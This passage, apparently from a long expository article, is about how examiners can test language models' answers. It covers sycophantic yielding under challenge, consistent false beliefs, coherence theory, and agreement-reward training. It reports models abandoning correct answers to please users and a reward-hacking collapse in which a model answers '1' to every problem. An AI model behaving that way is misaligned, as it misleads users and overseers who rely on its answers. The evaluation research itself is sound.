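which is positive only if a is less than c/(c + k). For Qwen3-4B on the exam questions, with long replies, the break-even point is 76%, and the model started at 66%. With Tran's figures for the bare challenge, it is only about 20%, and the model started at almost 60%. The rates depend on the difficulty of the questions, so a break-even point from one set may not apply to another.

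To judge how likely an answer is to be correct when a model keeps it under challenge, an examiner also needs w, the share of wrong answers that change when challenged. The share of wrong answers that are corrected is only a minimum for w, because some wrong answers change to different wrong answers.

Huang and Zhang found both patterns in newer models. In their arithmetic task, a model follows two numbers through several rounds of updates and says whether one of them ends above a threshold. When a user challenged Claude Sonnet 4.6, it usually redid the calculation. It showed its working in 15% of replies without a challenge and in 70% to 91% under four of the six polite challenges. Of the replies with working, 85% to 94% reached the right answer. A mild expression of doubt made it give up wrong answers 65 percentage points more often than right ones.

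Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly gave in without recalculating. When the user stated the opposite answer fairly confidently, it gave up right answers about 16 points more often than wrong ones, as in the last row of the worked example. The earlier cross-examinations of Sonnet on graduate-level science questions counted every change of answer as a failure, which would penalise Sonnet for correcting itself.

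### Persuasive wrong arguments

Objections often come with reasons, which may be wrong. Someone might tell the model that the pressure of the heated gas quadruples because the molecules move twice as fast and therefore hit the walls twice as hard and twice as often. This sounds plausible, but doubling the absolute temperature doubles the molecules' average kinetic energy, not their speed. That energy depends on the square of the speed, so typical speeds rise by a factor of about 1.4. The molecules hit the walls about 1.4 times as hard and 1.4 times as often, so the pressure doubles.

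A model that gives up a correct answer in response to a bad argument has failed to find the flaw in that argument. This is not capitulation in the strict sense, which means giving up an answer without being given an argument, but the examiner still ends up with a wrong answer and a plausible defence of it.

*How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) tested how much such arguments influence eight models on probability problems, with and without instructions to reason step by step. In one variation on the Monty Hall problem, the contestant wants one particular sheep rather than the car, and the host doesn't know that this sheep is special. After the host reveals the other sheep, the contestant should keep the original door, although the famous answer to the standard problem is to switch.

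Avena and colleagues added a wrong suggestion from the user to the problems. Relative to the original level, accuracy fell by 11% with a wrong answer alone, 7% with a wrong answer and a justification written by the researchers, and 34% with a wrong solution produced by another model. Step-by-step reasoning did not clearly reduce these losses.

The third version changed the wrong answer as well as the justification. It used one that a model had reached, which may have been more tempting than the one the researchers chose. The wrong answer was also part of the original question, so the models never had to abandon an answer they had already given. Even so, the result should worry anyone who uses one model to examine another, because a mistaken examiner would produce this kind of argument.

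The examinee's own reasoning can also hide the influence of a suggestion. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared six models' answers with and without a wrong suggestion in the question. Models were usually less likely to adopt the suggestion when they reasoned first. On questions it had answered correctly without the suggestion, OpenAI's o3-mini switched to the suggested answer 5.5% of the time when answering directly and 1.3% when reasoning first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate rose from 8% to 17% with reasoning.

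When models did move towards the suggestion while reasoning, Feng and colleagues found contradictions, miscalculations and invented facts in their reasoning. Its length, vocabulary and sentence structure hardly differed from those of uninfluenced reasoning. An examiner therefore has to check the steps, because a careful tone doesn't show that the model reached its conclusion independently.

Asking for an explanation before challenging an answer can also make an error harder to remove. Huang and Zhang replaced Sonnet's earlier answers with full calculations that each contained one wrong step. Under two kinds of bare challenge, Sonnet gave up the wrong answer 29 and 41 percentage points less often than when the conversation contained only the wrong result. It still corrected 57% and 38% of the faulty calculations, and abandoned only 6% and 4% of the correct ones. The experiment was small and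 tested only one model, but it suggests that an examiner should ask for a fresh calculation instead of a defence of the old one.

### Whether the right answer survives

A model that gives up a correct answer when challenged may have lost that answer, or may still have it but give a different one. In one sense the model always keeps the answer, because an objection changes only the conversation. If the examiner asks the original question in a new conversation, the model will usually give its original answer again.

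In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied the internal activity of three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters as the models gave up correct answers. They used science questions that each model answered correctly on its own but incorrectly when the user stated a wrong opinion. They then copied internal activity from a normal run into a run where the model yielded, one component at a time, to see which components restored the correct answer.

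When the user stated an opinion, a group of attention heads (components that move information between parts of the text) picked it up before the model had selected an answer. Later heads then retrieved the user's answer instead of the right one. Disabling a few of the early heads in Llama-3.1-8B removed most of the yielding and barely reduced accuracy on ordinary questions. In this case, the user's opinion seems to divert the model before it finds the right answer.

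Asking only "Are you sure?" involved a largely different group of attention heads. Chen and colleagues could still read the original, correct answer from several of them after the challenge. They conclude that these heads represent the correct answer as part of suppressing it.

That would be good evidence that the knowledge survives, but the heads may instead have recorded the model's earlier answer, whether or not it was correct. The models had first answered all these questions correctly, so the earlier answer was always the correct one. Testing questions that the model had first answered wrongly could separate the two explanations.

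Tran's results are a reason to take this possibility seriously. Tran trained a simple classifier to distinguish right from wrong first answers using Qwen2.5-7B's internal activity, then applied it to later answers without further training. Its score rose when the model switched to the right answer, but also when the model repeated a wrong one. The score seemed to depend on which answer the model kept rather than on whether that answer was right. On new questions, Llama-3-8B showed the same pattern but four other models did not, so the finding may not generalize.

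### Designing a neutral challenge

A neutral challenge should show neither the examiner's opinion nor a preferred answer. It might read: "Please check this answer, which may be right or wrong. Then give your final answer and your reasons." The examiner should use the same words after every answer, because objecting only to suspicious answers reveals which ones the examiner doubts. Long replies are better than short ones, and any formatting instruction should stay in the same place throughout.

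Some answers would change without any challenge, so the examiner also needs a comparison. Huang and Zhang copy each conversation, delete only the user's objection, and subtract the rate at which answers change in the copies from the rate in the originals. On longer arithmetic problems, Haiku changed up to 26% of its answers even when nobody objected.

Whether a model can see its earlier answer also affects how often it changes that answer. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked models which of two latitudes belonged to a city, then gave them advice from an imaginary second model. The first answer was visible in some runs and hidden in others. Across all kinds of advice, Google's Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the answer was hidden and 13% of the time when it was visible. When the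 answer was visible and the second model's advice was withheld, Gemma never changed it. This is another reason to put questions to a fresh copy of the model.

Kumaran and colleagues also calculated how much the advice should count. Suppose a model is 75% sure of its answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. With two possible answers, the model's confidence should fall to

(0.75 × 0.3) / (0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.7) ≈ 0.56.

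The model should be less sure but keep its answer. The models gave opposing advice too much weight compared with supporting advice. An examiner's objection is also some evidence if the examiner is usually right. A neutral challenge avoids this complication because it expresses no opinion.

The examiner also needs objections with arguments, because neutral challenges don't show whether a model responds to good reasons. On questions with known answers, the examiner can prepare a sound argument for the right answer and a flawed one for a wrong answer, then use both whether the model's first answer was right or wrong. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) pairs right and wrong suggested answers with right and wrong first answers in the same way. A model that changes its mind selectively should accept the sound argument when its first answer was wrong and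 reject the flawed one when its first answer was right.

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured how well four small models kept right answers when challenged and corrected wrong ones when given evidence. When a user proposed a wrong answer without evidence, Llama-3.1-8B gave up 70% of its right answers on average, and Qwen3-8B gave up 17%. When the models had been wrong and received a relevant reference note, Llama corrected 61% of its errors and Qwen 54%. A test of yielding alone would therefore miss that Qwen was slightly worse at learning from evidence. All four models corrected fewer errors when the same note was presented as the user's own opinion, so examiners should present evidence separately from any personal view. Ma and colleagues also found that training models not to yield often made them worse at accepting valid corrections.

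*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) scores whole conversations in a way that distinguishes giving in to pressure from changing a view because of new evidence. In one example, a user says that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. The model fails if it agrees merely because the user insists, or if it still disagrees after the user produces a verified message in which the colleague admits it.

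As with pass rates, the examiner has to estimate both flip rates for an unsolved question from solved ones, and the choice of solved questions makes a large difference. Huang and Zhang asked models for a verdict on each moral scenario 21 times. Pressure changed a model's verdicts nearly 40 percentage points more often on scenarios where they had varied widely than on scenarios where all 21 agreed. If the same holds for scientific questions, flip rates from easy textbook problems will be too low for research questions. The examiner can ask the unsolved question many times, see how much the answers vary, and use the flip rates from solved questions with similar variation. This precaution doesn't help when the model makes the same error every time.

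## False beliefs that stay consistent under questioning

A consistent error is a false answer that a model repeats or supports in its answers to related questions. Repeating or rewording the question does not expose it. A forecaster that predicts with certainty that every stock will rise by 150% is an extreme case, but a single wrong formula can also produce consistent errors.

### A formula that is wrong by a factor of two

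Suppose a model believes that an object with mass m and speed v has kinetic energy mv², when the correct formula is ½mv². For a 2 kg object moving at 3 metres per second, the model answers 18 joules instead of 9. This example is hypothetical, since even the small Qwen2.5-7B got the energy right in Mishra and colleagues' problem about the laboratory floor.

A model that calculates kinetic energy as mv² instead of ½mv² gives 18 joules for a 2 kg object moving at 3 metres per second. It gives the same answer if the examiner rewords the question and states the mass as 2,000 grams. It also gets the ratios right, since under either formula doubling the speed quadruples the energy and doubling the mass doubles it. If the object hits an identical one at rest and passes on all its motion, the model calculates 18 joules before the collision and 18 after. Its figure is always twice the correct one,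 so a check that only compares kinetic energies with one another can't find the mistake.

To find it, the examiner has to link energy to something else, such as work. Work is force times distance, and without friction, the work done on an object that starts from rest equals the kinetic energy it gains. A force of 3 newtons gives the 2 kg object an acceleration a of 1.5 metres per second squared. The distance d it needs to reach 3 metres per second follows from

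v² = 2ad,

so d is 9/3 = 3 metres, and the work is 3 × 3 = 9 joules. The model has now given 18 joules for the energy and 9 joules for the work that produced it, which is a violation.

But if the model also believes that v² = ad, it expects the object to need 6 metres and calculates 18 joules of work, so its answers are consistent again.

| Question | Correct answer | Model that believes only mv² | Model that also believes v² = ad |
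|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetic energy at 3 metres per second | 9 J | 18 J | 18 J |
| Effect of doubling the speed | four times the energy | four times | four times |
| Distance needed to reach that speed | 3 m | 3 m | 6 m |
| Work done over that distance | 9 J | 9 J | 18 J |
| Do energy and work agree? | yes | no | yes |

The two errors match for any force, not just this one, because the work always comes to ma × v²/a = mv².

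Someone with a low-friction track and a tape measure could show the error, since the object reaches 3 metres per second after 3 metres, not 6. The examiner can also catch it without an experiment by asking how long the object takes to reach that speed. At 1.5 metres per second squared, it takes 2 seconds. To cover 6 metres in that time, it would have to average 3 metres per second, but it reaches that speed only at the end.

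### Wrong answers from models that know better

A model can also confidently give a wrong answer even when it knows the right one. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues looked for such errors in trivia questions (*Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, 2025), and Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues repeated the search with more natural prompts (*HACK*, 2025).

The researchers tested what a model knew by showing it three example questions with answers and then asking it each test question six times, five of them with some randomness. They counted an answer as known only if all six replies matched it exactly. By this standard, three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters knew about two-thirds of the answers in TriviaQA and a third of those in Natural Questions.

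*HACK* then repeated the known questions with different introductions. In one, a child asks for help with a school project. In another, which contains deliberate spelling mistakes, two students only need to pass a test. Others ask for accurate answers. The models got about 4% to 14% of the known answers wrong, depending on the model, the questions and the introduction. Llama-3.1-8B had known that Greenland's national animal is the polar bear, but it answered Arctic fox when the introduction asked for truthful and "meticulously accurate" responses.

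Six matching answers do not prove that a model knows something, so Simhi and colleagues added a test. They shifted the models' internal activity in a direction associated with correct answers, which adds no new facts. This corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on TriviaQA questions classified as known, but only 5% to 7% of the errors on questions the models had always got wrong. The difference supports the classification, although most errors on known questions remained.

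The researchers measured certainty in three ways. The first was the probability the model gave to the first word or part-word of its answer, and the second was the gap between that probability and that of the next most likely option. The third, semantic entropy, groups several sampled answers by meaning and is low when nearly all of them mean the same thing. For each measure, the researchers set the threshold for "certain" where it best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors on known questions counted as certain in the first paper, and between 9% and 43% in the second.

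These are percentages of the errors, not of all answers. With natural introductions, Mistral-7B got about 9% of the known Natural Questions wrong, and by the first measure about 40% of those errors were certain, or roughly four confident errors for every 100 questions it could answer. The threshold for "certain" can also be low. In one of the first paper's tests, it was a probability of only 0.5 for Mistral. The version of Mistral trained to follow instructions is more worrying, because it gave about a fifth of its wrong answers a probability of at least 0.9.

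An examiner has a good chance of catching these errors, because the model answers the same question correctly in another setting. Asking again with the same introduction may not help, but a new conversation with a different introduction often will. Some errors do persist: when Simhi and colleagues compared the confident errors on Natural Questions under two introductions, 13% to 41% of the questions involved appeared in both sets, compared with 4% to 14% for random selections of errors.

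The first paper deliberately excluded errors in which the model believes a false answer. These errors are harder for an examiner because changing the introduction cannot bring out an answer the model never learned.

### Errors that models repeat

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted errors that models repeat, whether or not the models know the right answer. They asked each question once without random sampling and 15 times with it, and called an error consistent if all 16 answers had the same meaning. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models, from 1 to 72 billion parameters, on a set of science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many consistent errors, or slightly more.

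Semantic entropy did not reliably detect consistent errors. Across four models, it gave inconsistent errors a higher uncertainty score than right answers 82% to 92% of the time. For consistent errors, the figure was 36% to 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. This is almost true by definition, since semantic entropy measures variation and Tan and colleagues had selected errors that showed none. They suggest that such errors may come from common misconceptions in the training data, but did not test this. Training that rewards a model for giving consistent answers could also produce consistent errors.

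Newer models also make consistent errors. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 800 finance questions and up to ten kinds of variation on each, such as rewording, translation, reordered options and added irrelevant text. For each kind, it compared each model's answer to the original question with its answers to three variants. The table gives the results as counts.

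| | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent answers | 19,579 | 1,213 | 6% |
| Inconsistent answers | 1,577 | 801 | 34% |

Consistent answers were much more likely to be right than inconsistent ones, but 60% of the wrong answers were consistent too. Since 93% of the right answers were consistent, passing the check multiplied the odds that an answer was right by only about 1.5. In 78% of the consistent errors, the model gave exactly the same wrong answer every time.

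The two models also tended to fail on the same items. Both made a consistent error on 159 of 4,264 items, compared with about 45 expected if they had failed independently. Part of the excess may be due to hard questions, which any two models are more likely to get wrong. The same question could also count several times, once for each kind of variation.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found similarly that when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a science question from GPQA Diamond agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time. In a small follow-up with 48 questions, the figure for the newer Claude Opus 4.7 was 36%. On the 14 questions that GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both got wrong, they chose the same wrong option ten times, about twice as often as their general preferences among the options would predict. Ding warns that a few of the questions may be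 ambiguous or have the wrong official answer. A wrong official answer would make good models look as if they shared a misconception.

Step-by-step reasoning seems to make a model's remaining errors more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off. On GPQA Diamond, two wrong answers from the larger model to the same question matched 74% of the time with reasoning and 61% without. Wrong answers matched more often with reasoning in all ten comparisons. But reasoning also made the models more accurate, and the share of questions they answered correctly less than half the time fell by a factor of 2.7 on average. Reasoning therefore leaves fewer errors, but makes them harder to detect by repeating the question.

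*LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) tested language models on quantum field theory, and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 98.7%. Strong models usually applied the right physics but sometimes gave a familiar textbook result instead of answering the question. Rewording the question would probably not expose such an error, since each version could prompt the same result.

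Consistency may also be a poor guide to which of a model's answers to trust. Mancoridis and Hitzig found a link between self-consistency and medical mistakes, but when they compared concepts within the same model, how consistently the model used a concept did not predict how often it repeated known mistakes about it.

### When agreement is evidence

The philosopher C. I. Lewis gave the classic example of unreliable witnesses whose independent agreement makes a story credible. He argued in 1946 that two false witnesses would rarely tell the same story, because there are so many false stories each could tell. Lewis added that each witness must have at least a little credibility. Laurence BonJour disagreed in 1985, arguing that independent agreement is enough even if the witnesses have no credibility at first. Olsson's proof about individually worthless witnesses supports Lewis.

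The argument is easier to see in numbers. Suppose a question has 100 equally likely answers, and independent witnesses all give the same one.

| Chance that each witness is right | Wrong answers | Agreed answer is right, two witnesses | Agreed answer is right, three witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | spread evenly over the other 99 | 55% | 93% |
| 1%, the same as guessing | spread evenly over the other 99 | 1% | 1% |
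| 10% | half of them are the same tempting answer | 5% | 1% |

In the first row, both witnesses are right 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and agree on a wrong answer 0.8% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 / 99). When they agree, their answer therefore has a 55% chance of being right, compared with 10% for either witness alone. In the second row, the witnesses know nothing, so their agreement doesn't make an answer more likely to be right.

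In the last row, an answer the witnesses agree on is less likely to be right than one reported by a single witness. The witnesses haven't spoken to each other, but a common misconception leads them to the same mistake. This can also happen with language models. In Althoubi's experiment with the larger Qwen3 model, two wrong answers to a GPQA question usually matched, whereas Lewis assumed that false stories would differ from one another.

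Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved in 2003 that no measure of how well reports fit together can always pick the set of reports that is more likely to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy outlines their proof, which compares two sets of three reports from independent and somewhat credible witnesses. One set is more likely to be true if the witnesses have low reliability, and the other if they have high reliability. An examiner comparing two models' explanations has the same difficulty, because the more coherent explanation need not be the more probable one.

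Not everyone accepts the assumptions behind these proofs. Michael Huemer published an early version of the argument against BonJour in 1997, but he now thinks it misstates both independence and the lack of initial credibility. According to the encyclopedia, his new definitions allow BonJour's view to be true but don't prove it. The older definitions fit an examiner's problem well because they describe how often a false belief passes a check.

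Suppose that 20% of false beliefs pass each of three checks. If the checks are independent, the share that passes all three is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008,

or 0.8%. Of 1,000 false beliefs, eight would get through. But if the errors share one source, the same 200 beliefs may pass every time. The belief in mv² passes rewording, doubling the speed and doubling the mass for the same reason, so for this belief the three checks are worth no more than one.

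Partial dependence between checks can be almost as bad as full dependence. Suppose 10% of false beliefs belong to a set of mutually consistent errors that passes every check, and the rest pass each check independently about 11% of the time. One check lets through about 20% of false beliefs. Three checks let through just over 10%, and more checks of the same kind can't bring the figure below 10%.

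### How far an error has to spread

Coherentists, who hold that beliefs are justified by fitting together, can reply that coherence requires more than freedom from contradiction. BonJour also required many inferential links between beliefs, and he considered a system less coherent if it split into unconnected parts or left anomalies unexplained. On this view, a false belief in a well-connected subject has to distort more and more related beliefs, and eventually something will fail to fit.

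The kinetic-energy example supports this up to a point. When the examiner asks how long the object takes to cover its 6 metres, the model could keep its earlier answer consistent by giving 4 seconds instead of 2, which makes the average speed a sensible 1.5 metres per second. But the acceleration is then 0.75 metres per second squared, half of what 3 newtons should give a 2 kg object, so the model's answers imply that F = 2ma. By that law, a 2 kg object weighing about 20 newtons would fall with an acceleration of 5 metres per second squared, but the real figure is almost 10. To keep the real figure, the model has to give the object's weight as 40 newtons, so each repair gives the examiner another claim to check.

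A model that keeps changing its other answers to fit a false belief can eventually become consistent. If it doubled every force and every energy in physics, its answers would no longer contradict one another, because it would in effect be using a newton and a joule half the usual size. To detect this, the examiner would need a reference outside the model's answers, such as a spring scale marked in real newtons.

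The reply is also much weaker for isolated facts. Almost nothing else would change if Greenland's national animal were the Arctic fox, so a model with that false belief has few other answers to adjust. Scientific claims fall between these extremes. A wrong formula in mechanics affects many other answers, but a wrong assumption about one star may affect only a few. Even in mechanics, the examiner has to ask the right questions, because a model's answers about energy and work can conflict without anyone noticing until someone asks about both.

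The isolation objection to coherentism is that a system of beliefs can fit together perfectly and have no connection with the world. Most influential coherentists answer it by giving a special role to beliefs close to experience. In Paul Thagard's theory, for example, reports of observations have some acceptability independent of how well they fit with other beliefs. This makes the theory more plausible, but it also implies that agreement among a model's answers is not enough.

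### Checks that use separate knowledge

An examiner can judge a consistency check by what else a model would have to get wrong to pass it. A model that believes kinetic energy is mv² can pass a paraphrase check without any further error. To pass a check that compares kinetic energy with work, it also needs a false belief about distance that is wrong by exactly the right amount. Far fewer false beliefs pass checks that require a second, matching error.

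A check from another branch of physics is not always independent. If someone throws the 2 kg object straight up at 3 metres per second, it rises about 0.46 metres. Lifting it that far takes 9 joules (2 × 9.8 × 0.46), the same as its original kinetic energy. This check involves gravity, but the model calculates the height with the same wrong formula as in the earlier test, v² = ad. It gets 0.92 metres, and therefore 18 joules, so it passes.

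A remembered observation can be a better check for a false belief. A stone dropped from 5 metres lands at about 10 metres per second, but the incorrect formula v² = ad predicts 7. If the model learned the real speed from a worked example or a table of measurements, the examiner can ask for that speed in one conversation and for the calculation in another, then compare the two answers.

Models may not connect a claim with a fact that contradicts it, so the examiner often has to. Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, asked models to write up an impossible finding about a neutron star for a physics journal. Only one or two objected that a neutron star cannot have more than about 2.5 times the mass of the Sun. The others may have known this limit but not mentioned it, because their task was to write a paper rather than check the finding.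 An examiner could have found out by separately asking them for the greatest possible mass of a neutron star.

A second model adds separate knowledge only to the extent that its errors differ from the first model's. The larger Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error. Tan and colleagues used such differences to detect errors by training a classifier on one model's internal activity as it read another's answers. Adding Llama-3.1-70B in this way raised the detection score for Qwen2.5-7B's consistent errors on science questions from 0.83 to 0.88, where 0.5 is guessing. But the overlap between GPT-5.5's and Claude Opus 4.5's errors on finance questions suggests that an examiner should measure how often two models share errors before treating their answers as independent evidence.

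Measurements are the safest check, because a model's beliefs cannot affect them. For the torn star, astronomers can roughly estimate the size of the glowing surface from the brightness and temperature of its light. They can also estimate the gas's speed from its spectrum and work out how far it could have travelled since the star broke apart. If the surface is larger than that distance, something in the bubble explanation is wrong, even if the model's other answers are consistent.

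## Training models to pass consistency checks

Developers can use consistency checks to train models. In reinforcement learning, a common way to train models on hard problems, a model writes many answers to each problem, and a program adjusts the model to make the rewarded answers more likely. The program normally needs the correct answers to decide what to reward. Developers, like examiners, don't have correct answers to questions nobody can answer, so some have tried an agreement reward, which favors answers that match the model's other answers to the same question, whether or not they are right. A model trained this way should pass many consistency checks, so an examiner needs to know whether the training made its answers more accurate or only more consistent.

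### Rewarding the majority answer

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, 2025) tested the simplest agreement reward on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model.

1. The model writes 32 replies to each of 16 problems.
2. For each problem, a program finds the most common final answer.
3. Every reply that ends in this answer earns 1, and every other reply earns 0.
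4. The program adjusts the model so that replies with above-average rewards become more likely. The next step uses the adjusted model.

If 20 of the 32 replies to a problem end in 142, those 20 get a reward of 1 and the other 12 get 0, even if 142 is wrong.

The reward can still teach the model something, because the most common answer is often right when single replies are not. If a model gets a problem right 40% of the time and scatters its errors over dozens of wrong answers, the right answer will almost always win the vote. But if the other 60% of its replies share one wrong answer, that answer will usually win, and training will make it even more common.

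Shafayat and colleagues trained the model on three collections of problems and tested it on separate competition exams. At its best, it was about twice as accurate as before training. With two of the collections, it did about as well as a copy trained on the correct answers. The third collection, DAPO, has about 17,000 problems, mostly competition problems. Trained on DAPO, the model matched the copy at first, but its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the copy kept improving.

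After 1,200 steps on DAPO, the model answered every problem with a few stray words and the number 1. When asked how many positive perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5, it wrote "espionage" and then 1, instead of the correct answer, 8.

The training had found a strategy that earns the maximum reward. If all 32 replies to a problem are "1", the majority answer is "1", so every reply matches it and earns a reward of 1. The same is true of every other problem. A model that tries to solve a hard problem and reaches its most common answer 60% of the time earns an average of only 0.6. It could also earn the maximum by solving every problem correctly every time, but that is much harder to learn than always answering "1".

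The reward for self-agreement rose suddenly just as accuracy collapsed, so a developer who watched only the reward would have thought the training was going better than ever. The KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's choice of words had moved from the original model's, jumped at the same time. A developer could have used that jump as a warning sign without knowing the correct answers.

An examiner could easily catch this extreme case with an altered-premise check, as with the model that always answers "doubles" to questions about gas pressure, but a model that has become more consistent about ordinary mistakes would be harder to catch.

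### A correct calculation and a wrong answer

The same collapse can happen in science, even when the model can still do the work. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions and rewarded it for matching the majority of 16 replies. One question asks for a solution of sucrose in 100 grams of water in which 3.48% of the molecules are sucrose. That takes 0.2 moles of sucrose, and a mole of sucrose weighs 342 grams. The model correctly calculated

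0.2 × 342 = 68.4 grams,

then gave 0 as its final answer. It earned the full reward, because all its other replies also ended in 0.

In another reply, the model again derived the right formula and answered 0, this time for the top speed of a wheel that a constant torque drives against friction. *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example from mathematics, in which a model trained on majority votes correctly added 109 and 33 to get 142 and then concluded that the value was 0.

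The model's working shows that it knew some chemistry, though someone who marked only its final answers would conclude that it knew none. Because of the training, its final answers no longer followed from its working. An examiner can detect this by checking whether the final answer follows from the working, which is easy in the sucrose example and doesn't require already knowing the correct answer.

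### Why majority votes often work anyway

Majority votes can be wrong on many problems and still train a model almost as well as correct answers do, at least for a while. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) explain why in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. In each training step, every problem in a batch slightly pushes the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and the program adds up these pushes. With 256 problems in a batch, a problem's own push accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's reply to it, so a wrong majority on one problem does little harm by itself. The harm depends on whether errors on different problems push the parameters in the same direction.

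For B pushes of length 1, the length of their sum is

√(B × (1 + (B − 1)ρ)),

where ρ is their average alignment, from 0 for unrelated directions to 1 for identical ones. With 256 pushes, the sum has a length of 16 if they are unrelated and 256 if they are identical. In Qwen3-4B-Base, Wilson and colleagues measured an alignment of about 0.022 for pushes based on correct answers, on problems where the majority was right. This gives a sum of about 41. The errors that majority voting introduced had an alignment of 0.0004 or less, about the same as random rewards, so they largely cancelled.

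To separate the effect of the number of errors from that of their structure, the researchers reversed correct rewards in two ways. In one version, they reversed them at random. In the other, they reversed about as many by a fixed rule, penalising the longest correct replies and rewarding the shortest wrong ones. The last column of the table compares the direction of the resulting update with that of the update from training on correct answers. A value of 1 means the two updates have the same direction, 0 means their directions are unrelated, and a negative value means the resulting update points away from the other. Values slightly above 1 are due to measurement error.

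| Source of the rewards | Wrong rewards | Agreement in direction |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Random reversals | 20% | 1.01 |
| Random reversals | 31% | 1.04 |
| Reversals by length | 10% | 0.77 |
| Reversals by length | 20% | 0.29 |
| Reversals by length | 31% | −0.13 |

Training a model on its own majority answers can correct majority answers that were wrong. Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answer was initially wrong on 66 of 134 difficult test problems. After 20 training steps on other problems, its majority answer was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as chance variation would produce. Since the model hadn't trained on these problems, it must have improved at something that many problems share.

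Training on correct answers still did better over the whole run. On a set of 500 problems, the most common answer among 64 replies was right 74.7% of the time before training, 77.2% after 20 steps with the agreement reward, and 84.5% after 20 steps with correct answers. The agreement reward mostly made a single reply more likely to match the answer the model would already have reached by voting.

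These results don't contradict the collapse that Shafayat and colleagues found. Answering 1 to every problem is an error that all problems share, so training updates towards it add up instead of cancelling. At the start of training, the model's wrong answers differ from problem to problem, so the updates have little direction in common. Wilson and colleagues found that errors from successive steps already added up slightly faster than unrelated errors would, but they did not analyse the later part of their runs, where the model's output became much more random. Larger batches don't remove the danger, since Rahman and colleagues used 64 problems per step and their models still collapsed.

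Scientific misconceptions are also shared errors. A model that uses mv² as the formula for kinetic energy makes the same mistake on every kinetic energy problem, so rewarding agreement would probably reinforce the error. Wilson and colleagues expect majority voting to fail on widespread misconceptions for this reason, though they tested only mathematics.

### Labels that fit together

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) used consistency to choose training labels and got the best results so far for training without correct answers. Their method, internal coherence maximization, has a model label a collection of claims as true or false, searches for the set of labels that fits together best, and then trains the model on those labels.

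The score for a set of labels is

U = αP − I.

P measures how well the model can predict each label after seeing all the others, and is the sum of the log probabilities the model gives to the labels. I is the number of contradictions, such as labeling two different answers to the same arithmetic problem correct. The constant α sets the balance between P and I.

The search starts with about eight random labels. At each step, the program picks a claim, gives it the label with the highest probability under the model, given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions this causes. It keeps the change if the score rises. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, especially early in the search, so a few bad labels at the start don't trap it.

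In this method, the equivalent of the stock answer is to label every claim "true", which makes each label perfectly predictable from the others. The rule against contradictions prevents this by requiring, for instance, that "A is more helpful than B" and "B is more helpful than A" have different labels. When Wen and colleagues removed the rule on a task about which of two replies was more helpful and harmless, the search almost always ended with the same label on every claim.

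Even with the rule, reversing every label would not create a contradiction. The method relies on the pretrained model (one trained on a large body of text, with no further training) to give the correct labels a higher score than the reversed ones. Wen and colleagues give the example of claims about whether honesty is more harmless than lying. Labeling the sensible claims true and their opposites false fits the model's concept of harmlessness better than the reverse, so it gets a higher score.

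| Task | Trained on the method's labels | Trained on reference labels |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Checking school mathematics | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person's labels) |

In another task, the model had to tell which of two blog posts had a male author. It was right about 80% of the time, the same as after training on correct labels. Five human annotators gave perfectly consistent judgments but were right only 60% of the time.

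Wen and colleagues also trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet without human labels. They used a variant of the method to label 5,000 pairs of replies, trained a second model on these labels to score replies, and used its scores as rewards. On average, the assistant did as well as one trained with Anthropic's human labels, though it was better at chat and safety and worse at mathematics and code. These results are based on ratings from another Anthropic model, so they are weaker evidence than a count of correct answers.

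The method can only bring out ideas the pretrained model already has. Wen and colleagues showed this by testing it on a private preference for poems that mention the sun. They told the model only to choose the better poem, and its labels were no better than random guesses. A scientific theory that nobody has thought of yet could present the same difficulty. The method may help if the model has learned the true explanation but usually repeats a popular mistake, but if it has learned only the mistake, the most coherent labels will probably support that mistake.

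### When coherence leads to truth

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of when methods like these should work. They define the coherence of a set of answers a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on as

log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ given a₁) + log₂ P(a₃ given a₁ and a₂) + …,

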